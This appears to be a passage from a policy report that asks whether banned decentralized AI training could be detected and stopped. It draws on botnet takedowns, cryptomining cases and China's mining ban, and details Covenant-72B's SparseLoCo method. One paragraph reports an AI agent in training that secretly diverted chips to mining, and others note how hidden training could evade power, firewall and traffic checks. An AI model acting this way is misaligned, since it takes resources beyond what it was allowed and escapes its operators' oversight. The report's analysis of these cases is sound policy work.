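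Wang allegedly earned about $99 million from the service between 2018 and 2022. His customers used it to get past fraud checks. The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came through 911 S5, with losses of more than $5.9 billion.

Investigators first noticed 911 S5 through a much smaller fraud, in which criminals in Ghana and the United States used stolen cards to place about 2,525 orders with an online shop for the US military. In 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs named Wang as the owner. According to SecurityWeek, 911 S5 closed soon afterward but returned as Cloud Router in October 2023.

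Authorities in Singapore arrested Wang on 24 May 2024, according to Krebs on Security (2024). American investigators, working with Singapore, Thailand and Germany, seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers belonging to the old service and its successor, with court authorization. Wang had leased about half of his 150 servers from American providers, which put them within reach of American courts. The authorities also seized assets worth about $30 million, and the US Treasury sanctioned Wang, two associates and three companies.

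The 911 S5 takedown was one of the few that acted against the alleged operator, the servers, the money and the attempted comeback together. It helped that Wang was in a country willing to arrest him and owned property in several others, whereas GameOver Zeus's alleged administrator stayed in Russia. But the charges were still allegations when the department announced them, and 911 S5's customers could switch to other proxy companies, some of them very large.

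### Google's action against IPIDEA

IPIDEA had a daily pool of nearly 10 million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Its website advertised 6.1 million addresses, updated daily (The Hacker News, 2026). In one week of January 2026, more than 550 hacking groups that Google tracks used IPIDEA's exit points, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

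On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted the IPIDEA network, in an operation led by the company rather than the police. *No Place Like Home Network*, by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reports that the company took legal action against the domains used to control the devices and carry proxy traffic, and shared technical details of the network. Particle.news' *Google Dismantles IPIDEA Residential-Proxy Network After U.S. Court Order*, a brief news summary, gives a US court order as the legal basis.

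Google also introduced automatic protections for Android users, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). These work through Play Protect, a security program on certified Android devices that can warn owners about an app and disable it. Google runs Play Protect, so it can block an app without a court order. But many of the cheapest television boxes use an unofficial version of Android without Play Protect, so for those Google had to rely on cutting off the control domains.

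Google's action removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's pool but impaired only some of its infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. The pool was still much smaller five months later, but IPIDEA had found another way to serve its customers.

### How Kimwolf grew inside the proxy networks

Criminals also used proxy networks to recruit devices for other botnets. A home router blocks outside connections, but a proxy device is already behind it, and many proxy services failed to stop customers from sending traffic through the proxy device to other devices in the same home. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet used this flaw, notably in IPIDEA's network, to find and infect Android devices. By January 2026 Kimwolf had spread to more than two million devices, Krebs on Security reported, and its operators were using them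 for record-breaking DDoS attacks.

Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, published details of the method that month, and dozens of proxy companies then fixed their networks. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) says this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could manage more easily. A security executive quoted in Doyle's *Dutch police, NCSC take down major botnet* (2026) says that in March an operation against Kimwolf and another botnet, Aisuru, took down four botnets with more than three million devices.

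Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, said in Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) that companies reselling other firms' proxies were far slower to fix the hole. Infected boxes in people's homes therefore stayed exposed even after the larger companies had acted.

### Seventeen million devices, 200 servers

On 2 June 2026 the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Centre described the takedown of a botnet with at least 17 million devices. A researcher had reported the botnet to the center, which informed the police, according to NCSC (2026). Together they identified 200 servers, all in the Netherlands, that controlled the devices. The police seized several of the servers from a hosting company for their investigation, and the company itself took the botnet offline because criminals were using it.

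Slashdot's *Botnet of More Than 17 Million Devices Dismantled* (2026) cites an NL Times report that linked the botnet to ASOCKS, a Russia-based proxy company, and says it was unclear how the devices had become part of the botnet. The center's statement does not name a company or explain how the devices were counted, so the link to ASOCKS and the botnet's size are less certain than the takedown.

Dutch authorities and a hosting company were able to stop such a large botnet because its operator had put the control servers in one country. A decentralized training network would have the same weakness if its coordinator ran on servers in one country, even if its nodes were spread across many.

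### NetNut and its listed owner

In May 2026, somebody copying pages from the website of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism flooded it with requests from 1.35 million IP addresses. Qurium, which hosts the site, says in its timeline *#Op NutCracker* (2026) that it traced the traffic to NetNut. NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq that had just reported quarterly revenue of $11.7 million, up 64%.

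In June several security firms linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet made up largely of television boxes. One clue was that a domain used to control Popa had belonged to Ninjatech, a company founded by NetNut's vice president of research and development, Moishi Kramer. Kramer told Krebs that Ninjatech had closed about five years earlier after selling a software kit called Popa to other companies. He said he no longer controlled the domain, and that neither he nor NetNut ran the botnet.

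The Ninjatech connection alone would not show who was using Popa in 2026, because code and domains can change hands. Synthient had more direct evidence, having observed traffic from NetNut's customers leaving devices that ran Popa. Alarum said the researchers' reports contained "flawed deductions" and rejected the description of its technology as a botnet.

On 2 July the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains with help from Lumen and the Shadowserver Foundation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) says that Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control devices in violation of Google's terms of service, and that Play Protect disabled apps containing NetNut's code. Bloomberg, quoted by the law firm Glancy Law, reported that the FBI had been investigating for more than a year and that its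 seizure notice mentioned NetNut's administrators and users.

The FBI's banner first appeared on netnut.com, while the company's main sales site, netnut.io, stayed up. Some commentators thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) cites experts who replied that both domains belonged to the same operation and that differences between registrars and jurisdictions can delay a seizure. By 7 July the FBI had also seized netnut.io and Alarum's own domain.

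Qurium estimated that the operation disconnected 60% of the infected devices within a day. Alarum itself then contributed to the shutdown. On 4 July it announced that it would pause traffic for several days while it investigated, and soon afterward Popa stopped routing traffic through any of the nodes Qurium had identified. Some resellers in China were still active during the shutdown.

Alarum had reasons to cooperate that an anonymous botnet operator lacks. Its share price fell 21% on the day of the seizure. Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* reported that the company promised to work with law enforcement, but said the FBI had not formally contacted it or NetNut. Investors have since sued it. The *Alarum Technologies complaint* (2026) quotes the company's annual report, which listed among NetNut's advantages that websites would not block its data collection.

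Nobody knows exactly how many devices NetNut lost. Google estimated that the network had at least two million devices, while Lumen counted between 1.5 million and 2.5 million addresses a day. Nokia saw 750,000 sources in 24 hours on 26 of the botnet's relay servers, of which there were at least 359. Scaling that count to 359 servers gives about 10 million, but this assumes that the other relays were equally busy and that no device used more than one.

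### XCPE and the manufacturer that infected its own products

In the XCPE case, the manufacturer had put the malware in the set-top boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong Technology, a Chinese maker of Android devices, developed the backdoor and ran the botnet for profit. The botnet included more than 1.3 million boxes. Videostrong sold access to what Google calls criminal affiliates, who used their software to enroll the boxes in proxy networks, install more malware or carry out advertising fraud. Rijo's *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) describes boxes that recorded views of ads nobody had seen.

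Manufacturers must pass Google's tests to sell certified Android devices. Videostrong got around the tests by loading the malicious code only after a TV box had been started for the first time, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). The malware then switched off Play Protect's app checks. If an owner deleted the main component, the box reinstalled it from another part of its storage at the next restart.

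In late October 2026 Google and its partners disconnected the botnet. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、テレビ接続機器130万台のボットネット解体* (2026) lists Japan's National Police Agency among the partners. Google took legal action against the domains and servers that Videostrong used. Google and its partners also took down the control domains of Videostrong's affiliates. Google expects this to cut off at least 10 million more devices, since the affiliates also spread their software in other ways, but it has a stake in the matter because advertising fraud harms its main business.

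Google also banned Videostrong, including any future subsidiaries, from making certified Android devices or supplying software to companies that do. The ban is severe for a manufacturer that needs certification, and Google could impose it without a trial. But any manufacturer can use the open-source version of Android without certification, as the makers of the BadBox 2.0 devices did.

The takedown left the malware on boxes already in people's homes, including some certified models. As of 8 November, Google had published no removal steps, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026). Owners would have to either keep a box whose backdoor reinstalls itself or pay to replace the box.

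Google's control over apps and certification would be of limited use against AI training. A contributor with a suitable chip in a desktop computer or rented server can install training software without going through an app store.

### Buying replacement capacity from rivals

After the IPIDEA operation, Google saw proxy companies that had lost devices buy capacity from their competitors and resell it. IPIDEA did this for months. Customers could therefore keep using the same brand while their traffic went through another company's network. NetNut's reseller program let other companies sell access to its network under their own names, and Google believes many popular proxy brands did so.

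This helps to explain why the NetNut seizure mattered to so many sellers. Brundage said NetNut had become much more popular after the action against IPIDEA, so some of the demand had apparently moved there. Five days after NetNut lost its first domains, a company called NexIP was advertising to NetNut's customers. The advertisement, 中华网's *代理IP服务商NetNut因采用大规模不合规IP已被FBI查封，NexIP为你提供替代方案* (2026), offered home connections from about $0.80 per gigabyte and promised that they did not come from infected devices.

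Resale makes it harder to tell whether a takedown has worked, because a proxy brand may stay in business after its botnet has collapsed, and two brands may sell the same devices. The important measure is the number of devices the whole market can still use, but nobody has published a reliable count from before and after these operations. Google tracked 316 groups of hackers using NetNut in one week of June 2026 and more than 550 using IPIDEA in January, but these figures describe different networks, so they don't show a decline.

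Google concluded that it had to target several connected providers to have a lasting effect. The XCPE operation came closer to doing so by attacking the affiliates' domains as well as Videostrong's. Operation Endgame similarly targets several malware suppliers at once.

An AI training group that lost its contributors could likewise try to rent chips from someone else, but its contributors would be harder to replace than the devices in a proxy network. A proxy customer needs a home connection only long enough to pass on a request, and almost any connected device can provide it. A training node needs a capable chip and an up-to-date copy of all or its share of the model, and it has to work for much longer.

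### What the device owners agreed to

NetNut's defenders say that people agreed to share their connections. Kramer described Popa as software that used a small part of a device's bandwidth and started only after an app got the user's consent. Alarum said that NetNut put "significant emphasis" on notice and consent, vetted customers and monitored for misuse.

The researchers' tests contradict much of this. Synthient examined more than 20 publishers whose apps contained genuine Popa code and found none that asked for consent. Only the newest versions of Popa could display a consent request. Spur, another company that tracks proxies, reported that individuals could buy access to NetNut without meaningful checks, and that some resellers required only a disposable email address and $5 in cryptocurrency.

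Kramer also argued that a developer cannot control what buyers do with software after selling it. XCPE shows how difficult it can be to assign responsibility in a software supply chain. According to Google's report, infected boxes routinely downloaded code belonging to several proxy companies, including Honeygain, which is owned by the Lithuanian company Oxylabs. Oxylabs did not respond to Krebs. The owners of the boxes had not agreed to anything, but the presence of Honeygain's code does not prove that the company knew how it got there, because distributors can earn money by installing such code.

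Spur found proxy code in more than 42% of the smart TV apps in LG's store and more than a quarter of those in Samsung's. Many of these apps disclose this in the fine print and let users opt out. But few people read a legal document on a television with a remote control, and a child can enroll the household by installing a game. Corrons and Rubín point out in *Your IP, Their Traffic* (2026) that even people who share bandwidth for a reward may not realize that a stranger's traffic will leave through their home connection.

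Google accepts that some users knowingly install proxy software to earn money from spare bandwidth. In the forum thread *Disrupting the largest residential proxy network*, posted by cdrnsf, one commenter objected that Google's action seemed to target networks even when users were happy to participate. The objection has some force, because disabling a control domain disconnects every device that depends on it, whether or not its owner agreed to take part.

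Television companies have mostly prohibited proxy apps, whether or not the owner consents. Amazon bans apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku reportedly bars developers from using proxy kits. LG announced in July 2026 that it would suspend apps that turn its televisions into proxies.

Consent is much clearer in open AI training projects than in these proxy networks, which would weaken the case for police to alter contributors' machines. If a legislature banned a training run, clearer consent might also make each contributor easier to hold responsible, because they could hardly claim that their device had joined without their knowledge.

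## Illicit cryptocurrency mining: policing computation itself

Cryptocurrency miners use a device's processor, as AI training does, whereas the customers of a proxy network use its internet connection. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to a currency's public ledger. Their machines make enormous numbers of guesses until one passes a mathematical test, and the first miner to succeed earns new coins. Most miners join a pool, a service that divides the guessing and the coins among its members. Each guess is independent of the others, so a mining network that loses half its machines continues at half speed.

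Cryptocurrency mining is legal in many countries. Police get involved when miners steal computing power, and a few governments also forbid people to mine on their own machines. China's national ban is a closer parallel to a limit on AI training than the thefts are, but the thefts are better documented.

### Retadup's hijacked computers

Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, by putting disguised shortcuts on USB sticks and other connected drives. It usually installed a program that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine. The miner stopped whenever the owner opened Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists what is using the processor, so an owner checking why the computer was slow would not see it there.

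Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes how the Czech antivirus company began monitoring the worm closely in March 2019. Infected computers regularly contacted a command server for instructions, and Avast found a flaw in this exchange that would let whoever controlled the server make the malware destroy itself by sending a certain reply.

Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast contacted the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. The location was partly luck, since the main server had regularly moved from country to country, according to *La cybergendarmerie* (2020), an article on the website of the French town Fort-Mahon-Plage. Avast also remembered that the colonel in charge of the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit had told a security conference two years earlier that he wanted antivirus companies to work with his force when they found a botnet.

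The preparations took about three months. The hosting company gave the police a copy of the server's disk, and the police gave Avast the parts that contained no personal data about victims. Avast tested the cleanup on its own machines and wrote a program to warn it of new versions of the worm. Avast and the police had to avoid alerting the operators, who might have installed ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers before losing control.

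In July 2019 a prosecutor approved the plan, and the police replaced the command server with one that sent the self-destruct reply. Several thousand computers contacted the new server in the first second. The FBI took down the US parts of the command network, and by 8 July the operators had lost control. The original server had also distributed the mining jobs, so even computers that had not yet been cleaned received no new jobs.

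Avast had counted 850,000 cleaned infections by the time it published its account, and InCyber later put the total at more than 1.26 million. These counts are probably more reliable than most botnet figures because each computer reported an identifier based on its hard disk's serial number.

The French police had removed software from computers in many countries without asking those countries' governments. Watin-Augouard, a retired gendarmerie general, defended this in InCyber. The infected computers contacted the server every 30 seconds, he wrote, and the police merely answered with an empty order that cancelled the earlier ones. The French sent no new program, whereas in the later Emotet and Qakbot operations, police had the infected computers download a file. He added that no foreign state had suffered damage or complained, and that French law protects actions taken for computer security.

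His argument is reasonable for a worm that nobody wanted, but he acknowledged that no court had ruled on the question. The argument would be weaker against a banned AI training run, because a foreign government that still allowed such training could object.

Silicon UK's *French Cyber Police Takedown Paris-based Botnet* says the suspects were reportedly still at large after the takedown, and repeats a report that they had made millions of euros since 2016. Avast could see much smaller earnings of 53.72 Monero, then worth about $4,200, in one of the operators' pool accounts over nearly a month. The operators may have had other accounts, and they also distributed ransomware and a password stealer. But $4,200 spread across hundreds of thousands of infected computers is a few cents per machine at most.

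The average infected computer had fewer than three processor cores. Machines like these can earn a little from mining because even a slow computer may guess a winning answer, but they are far too weak to help train a large language model. Anyone who wanted to steal computing power to train AI would have to take it from data centers.

### Charles Parks and the unpaid cloud bills

Cloud companies rent out data-center machines by the hour and often bill for them afterward. From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two such companies without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Bitdefender reported that he ran thousands of powerful rented machines. One company lost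 $2.5 million and the other more than $969,000. Prosecutors did not name them, but Data Center Dynamics concluded from the headquarters prosecutors described that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft, respectively.

Parks told one provider that he was building an online training business that would serve 10,000 students at once. He persuaded the companies to raise his usage limits and let him pay later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024).

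The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, but he put them off. One of them suspended accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". But Parks had opened five accounts there under various names, and twice he was using a new one within a day of a suspension, as Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. The provider could identify bad accounts but evidently did not link new ones to Parks in time, even though he registered some accounts with email addresses from companies he ran.

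The criminal case took much longer than the suspensions. Parks boasted on YouTube in September 2022 about the "crypto script" that had made him rich. Authorities arrested him in April 2024, two years and eight months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

An earlier case followed a similar course. In 2017 and 2018, Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, impersonated Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games, and obtained about $5.4 million of cloud computing, nearly all of it from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, he was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by data usage. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

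Ho persuaded AWS to keep supplying him after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid, according to The Star (2022). AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" for payment without success. The Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) describes how investigators then traced one of Ho's user names to his social media accounts. They arrested him in September 2019, and a court later sentenced him to 10 years, a term that also covered other offenses.

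In both cases the providers reacted mainly to missing payments. AWS had little reason to cut Ho off for using an extraordinary amount of computing, since a cloud company wants large customers. A banned AI training run that paid its invoices on time would not raise the same alarm. The cryptocurrency Parks mined was worth less than a third of what the computing should have cost him, so a miner who paid full price would have lost money. People training a model don't expect to recover their costs within the month, and might well pay. A cloud company would then need some other reason to look into the account, which is one argument for making such companies check who their customers are.

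### Stolen AI chips

Thieves have since started using the kinds of chips used for AI. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. Attackers used stolen login details to mine cryptocurrency at the expense of several AWS customers. They ordered both ordinary machines and machines with AI chips, and tried to use all the computing capacity the customers' accounts allowed. The mining software was running within 10 minutes of the break-in.

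AWS detected the campaign by combining several signals. The attackers logged in from unfamiliar networks and places and made requests that were unusual for those accounts. Their machines then contacted internet addresses associated with mining. Where customers had turned on closer monitoring, AWS could also recognize a mining program as it ran. AWS sells this detection service and called it highly effective, but did not say how long the miners ran or what they cost the customers.

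A miner earns coins within minutes, so stolen chips are worth having even if the owner takes them back the same day. They would be less useful for training, because a node contributes nothing until it finishes a round of work, which took about 45 minutes for INTELLECT-1. A coordinator that relied on stolen chips would constantly have to replace nodes.

Attackers have also built botnets from AI equipment. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that a campaign active that same November had hijacked clusters of powerful computers running AI software and added them to a self-spreading botnet. Such a network needs far fewer machines than one built from home and small-office computers to deliver the same computing power, and investigators who look mainly in homes and small offices would miss it.

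In another case, the unauthorized mining came from an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other software tools. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training the agent, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of mining. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), says the researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in. The alerts kept coming at irregular times over several training runs, so the researchers compared them with the training logs and found that the agent had started the activity itself. It had diverted some of the AI chips to mining, although none of its tasks called for this.

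These researchers owned or controlled the chips, kept detailed logs and watched the training as it happened. They still learned about the mining from a firewall, because the agent had to communicate with outside machines to mine. An unauthorized training job on the same chips might do so too, but a firewall would be less likely to recognize the traffic, since mining, unlike hidden training, has been a common security problem for years.

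### China's ban of 2021

China had the world's largest mining industry until 2021, when it banned mining and cryptocurrency trading. The government cited risks to financial stability and the need to save energy, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Intensive crackdowns by early summer led to a blanket ban in September. Many of those affected had bought their own machines and wanted to keep running them, as contributors to a banned training run would.

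The best-known figures on what happened next come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which measures each country's share of Bitcoin's hashrate, the total number of guesses miners make per second. Forkast reports that China's share in this data, previously the largest, fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September, Chinese miners reappeared with 30.47 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By January 2022, China's share was 21.1%, second only to the United States with 37.8%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributed the resurgence to covert operations.

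An industry of that size could hardly have shut down completely and rebuilt within weeks. More likely, many miners kept running and hid their locations. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, said in The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* that it was unclear how many Chinese miners had actually unplugged in July and August. He added that miners there seemed "more comfortable sharing their location again".

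The researchers could not observe mining sites directly, so they relied on location data from a handful of pools. The set of pools changed over time and together covered only 32–38% of the world's mining. A pool normally infers a miner's location from the connecting internet address, which the miner can disguise with a VPN or a relay. Retadup's operators had a different reason for relaying their victims' mining traffic through their command server, but the effect was that a pool would have seen a couple of busy machines there instead of hundreds of thousands in Latin America.

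More recent figures come from Luxor, a mining company that publishes its own map. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that Luxor's update for the last quarter of 2025 put China third, behind the United States and Russia, with 14.05% of the world's hashrate, up from 13.8% the previous quarter. LexisNexis also gives 14% for the end of October, but its figure comes from Hashrate Index, which Luxor runs, so it does not confirm the estimate independently.

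China's share seems to have fallen by a third since January 2022, though the change of method may explain some of the drop. But the amount of mining grew, as Luxor's share corresponds to about 145 exahashes per second, almost five times Cambridge's figure for September 2021. Power use has probably grown much less, because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. A government that judged its ban only by the country's share of world mining would have seen progress while the banned activity multiplied. An AI limit measured in FLOP would have the same problem, because better chips let a group of the same size do more computation every year.

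### How inspectors can find a mine

Inspectors looking for hidden mines can use site visits, network addresses and, most obviously, electricity records. A mining machine draws nearly the same power day and night, because every idle hour is lost income, while most homes and workshops use much less at night. A power company can search its records for customers whose consumption is both high and flat. If miners bypass the meter, the company can look for places where it delivers more electricity than its customers pay for.

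Steady power use alone is weak evidence of mining, since cold stores, some factories and ordinary data centers also run around the clock. An inspector can usually tell by visiting, because a hall full of mining machines is hot, loud and hard to mistake for anything else. But someone has to decide to visit, and local officials may not investigate closely when a business buys power nobody else wants.

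Internet providers can also find miners by the network addresses they connect to. A miner in a pool has to fetch work from the pool's servers and send back results, and pools publish those servers' addresses so that miners can join. A provider can therefore search its flow records for customers who connect to those servers, just as researchers found Raptor Train's devices through their shared servers. Miners can avoid pools by working alone, but they still need up-to-date data from the currency's public ledger for their guesses to count. A VPN or private relay hides the pool's address from the provider, but the provider can still see a steady connection to the relay.

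These methods work best on large sites that rely on the public grid. LexisNexis reports that cheap electricity and a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces have drawn individuals and companies back to mining. The data centers may make mines harder to notice, since a building that uses a lot of electricity at all hours attracts less attention near others that do the same.

Bitcoin's payment system gave miners another reason to continue. Bitcoin issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them, so when some Chinese miners shut down, everyone still running earned more. Each successful raid therefore slightly increased the reward for the mines that inspectors had missed. Decentralized AI training has no such built-in effect. When contributors leave, those who remain must work longer to finish the same model, and a few departures may persuade others that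 the run will never be completed.

Because of the ban, the United States overtook China as the largest cryptocurrency mining country, and China's remaining miners had to hide their operations. But the government did not end mining, even though it controlled the territory and could inspect any building.

### Power and traffic as evidence of AI training

Electricity bills could not have exposed Retadup or Parks. Retadup's operators spread the consumption over hundreds of thousands of households, each of which paid for its own share. Parks used machines in the providers' data centers, where his consumption was part of a much larger total. Power records can expose miners who gather many machines at their own site, but not miners like these, and the same would apply to AI training.

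A warehouse of AI chips would be conspicuous on the grid, but a single Nvidia H100 uses less power than an electric kettle. The home of a contributor with one or two chips would be hard to distinguish from a home with an electric heater. Training might produce a more distinctive pattern of power use than mining, because the chips do less work while nodes exchange updates. An inspector would need detailed readings from the right meter to see it, and a site could conceal it by giving the chips other work during the exchanges.

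Mining and training differ more sharply in their network traffic. Miners exchange only short messages, but investigators know which addresses to look for because mining pools publish them. Training nodes have to exchange updates that can run to gigabytes for a large model, so their traffic is much easier to notice. But an underground group would not publish its coordinator's address, so investigators would first have to distinguish training from other large transfers, such as backups or video.

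## Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B: how two decentralized training runs worked

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, two decentralized training runs completed in 2026, used quite different methods. Each Covenant-72B node trained a complete copy of the model and exchanged compressed updates about three times an hour, while each Pluralis-8B node held only one slice of the model and exchanged data with other machines almost constantly. Both projects were open and lawful, and their developers published detailed accounts of the methods and the services they relied on.

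### From DiLoCo to SparseLoCo

Much low-communication training builds on DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t, every node has the same model, with weights θ(t). Node r trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r(t,H). Its pseudo-gradient is the difference:

Δ_r = θ(t) − θ_r(t,H)

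The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared model. In its simplest form, with R nodes, the update is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (1/R) × Σ Δ_r

Here α controls how far the shared model moves. Suppose α is 1, a weight starts at 0.50, and two nodes finish the round with 0.46 and 0.52. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.04 and −0.02, which average 0.01. The shared weight becomes 0.49, the average of the two nodes' final weights.

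With DiLoCo, nodes exchange updates less often, but each pseudo-gradient is still as large as the model. At the usual 32 bits per value, a model with 72 billion weights produces a pseudo-gradient of 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI describes two common ways to shrink pseudo-gradients. Quantization stores each value in fewer bits, such as 8 in INTELLECT-1 and 4 in a later version of DiLoCo. Sparsification sends only some of the values, often the largest. Both methods discard information, so nodes often store what they did not send and add it to a later update, a technique called error feedback.

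SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines all of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, set out the calculation, which we can write in four lines:

c_r = β × e_r + Δ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(c_r))

e_r(next) = c_r − s_r

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (1/R) × Σ s_r

The node first multiplies its leftovers from earlier rounds, e_r, by β, which was 0.95 in this run, and adds them to the new pseudo-gradient. Top-k then keeps only the largest values, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The node sends the result, s_r, and stores the rest for the next round. Every node then averages the updates it has received and arrives at the same new model.

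Error feedback keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. If a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, it may be too small to send at first. But the stored amount grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and would approach 0.2 if the node never sent it. Eventually it becomes one of the largest values, and the node sends it.

SparseLoCo divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each value sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its rounded size and 12 for its position in the block. This makes the update 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one. A more elaborate code could describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but the researchers found that it slowed the process too much.

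### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, a company that develops AI using blockchains, trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips could take part without prior approval. In each round, the nodes trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Their chips were therefore training about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though that model was a seventh of the size.

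Because anyone could join, a contributor could send useless updates or copy someone else's to collect a reward. Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet to prevent this. A machine called the validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies one node's update, and measures again. The validator tests only some of the nodes this way in each round, but it keeps a running rating of the nodes and runs quicker checks on all of them, such as whether a node is working from the current model.

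The validator also checks whether each node trained on its assigned text. If a node's update improves predictions on random text more than on its assigned text, the node gets a negative score, since it may have copied its work. The software adjusts the size of each update so that no single node can dominate the average.

An average of 24 nodes submitted updates in each round, and the validator selected about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. With this surplus, another node could quickly replace one that dropped out. At least 70 nodes contributed over the run. The true number may be higher because the researchers counted blockchain identifiers, which can change owners.

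The run still needed people to supervise it. When fewer nodes took part than expected, the developers extended the training schedule. Later, when the model's progress began to level off, they lowered α from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on some other tests, including HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 is a modest standard because it dates from 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

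### How much data the nodes exchanged

The paper does not state the size of an update, but we can calculate it from the compression method. Each update contained one in 64 of 72 billion values, or about 1.1 billion, which take up 2 gigabytes at 14 bits each. Each node uploaded one update per round. It then downloaded the updates the validator had selected, which came to about 33 gigabytes in an average round, or 31 if it skipped its own. At one round every 21 minutes, a node would have uploaded about 130 gigabytes a day and downloaded more than 2 terabytes.

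These amounts are hard to reconcile with the link speeds in the paper. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds with 20 nodes, none of which exceeded 110 megabits per second for uploads or 500 for downloads. At those speeds, the transfers would have taken about 12 minutes. The numbers fit much better if the limits apply to each of a node's eight chips instead of to the whole node.

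The paper also cites a smaller SparseLoCo run, with 8 billion weights and 15 nodes, which allows a second check. The table shows how long the transfers should have taken under each reading, assuming both runs used the same compression.

| Run and reading of the speed limits | Upload | Download | Total | Reported exchange time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion weights, limit per node | 143 s | 598 s | 741 s | 70 s |
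| 72 billion weights, limit per chip | 18 s | 75 s | 93 s | 70 s |
| 8 billion weights, limit per node | 16 s | 49 s | 65 s | 12 s |
| 8 billion weights, limit per chip | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s | 12 s |

The per-chip reading does not match exactly either, but overlapping uploads and downloads could explain most of the difference for the larger run, and processing time could explain it for the smaller one. If it is right, a Covenant-72B node needed roughly 0.9 gigabits per second for uploads and 4 for downloads, far more than a typical home connection provides. Servers with eight B200 chips are also normally kept in data centers, so most contributors were probably companies or people renting them, rather than hobbyists at home.

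Each node uploaded its updates to its own storage account at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and the other nodes downloaded them from there, so contributors did not have to accept incoming connections. This setup also affects how easily a network operator could recognize the traffic.

### Pluralis-8B

The startup Pluralis Research designed its system, Agora, for smaller machines. A consumer graphics card does not have enough memory to train a model with 8.6 billion weights, so Pluralis split the model's 32 layers into seven slices of four or six layers each (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Each node held one slice, and several nodes held copies of the same slice so that they could work in parallel.

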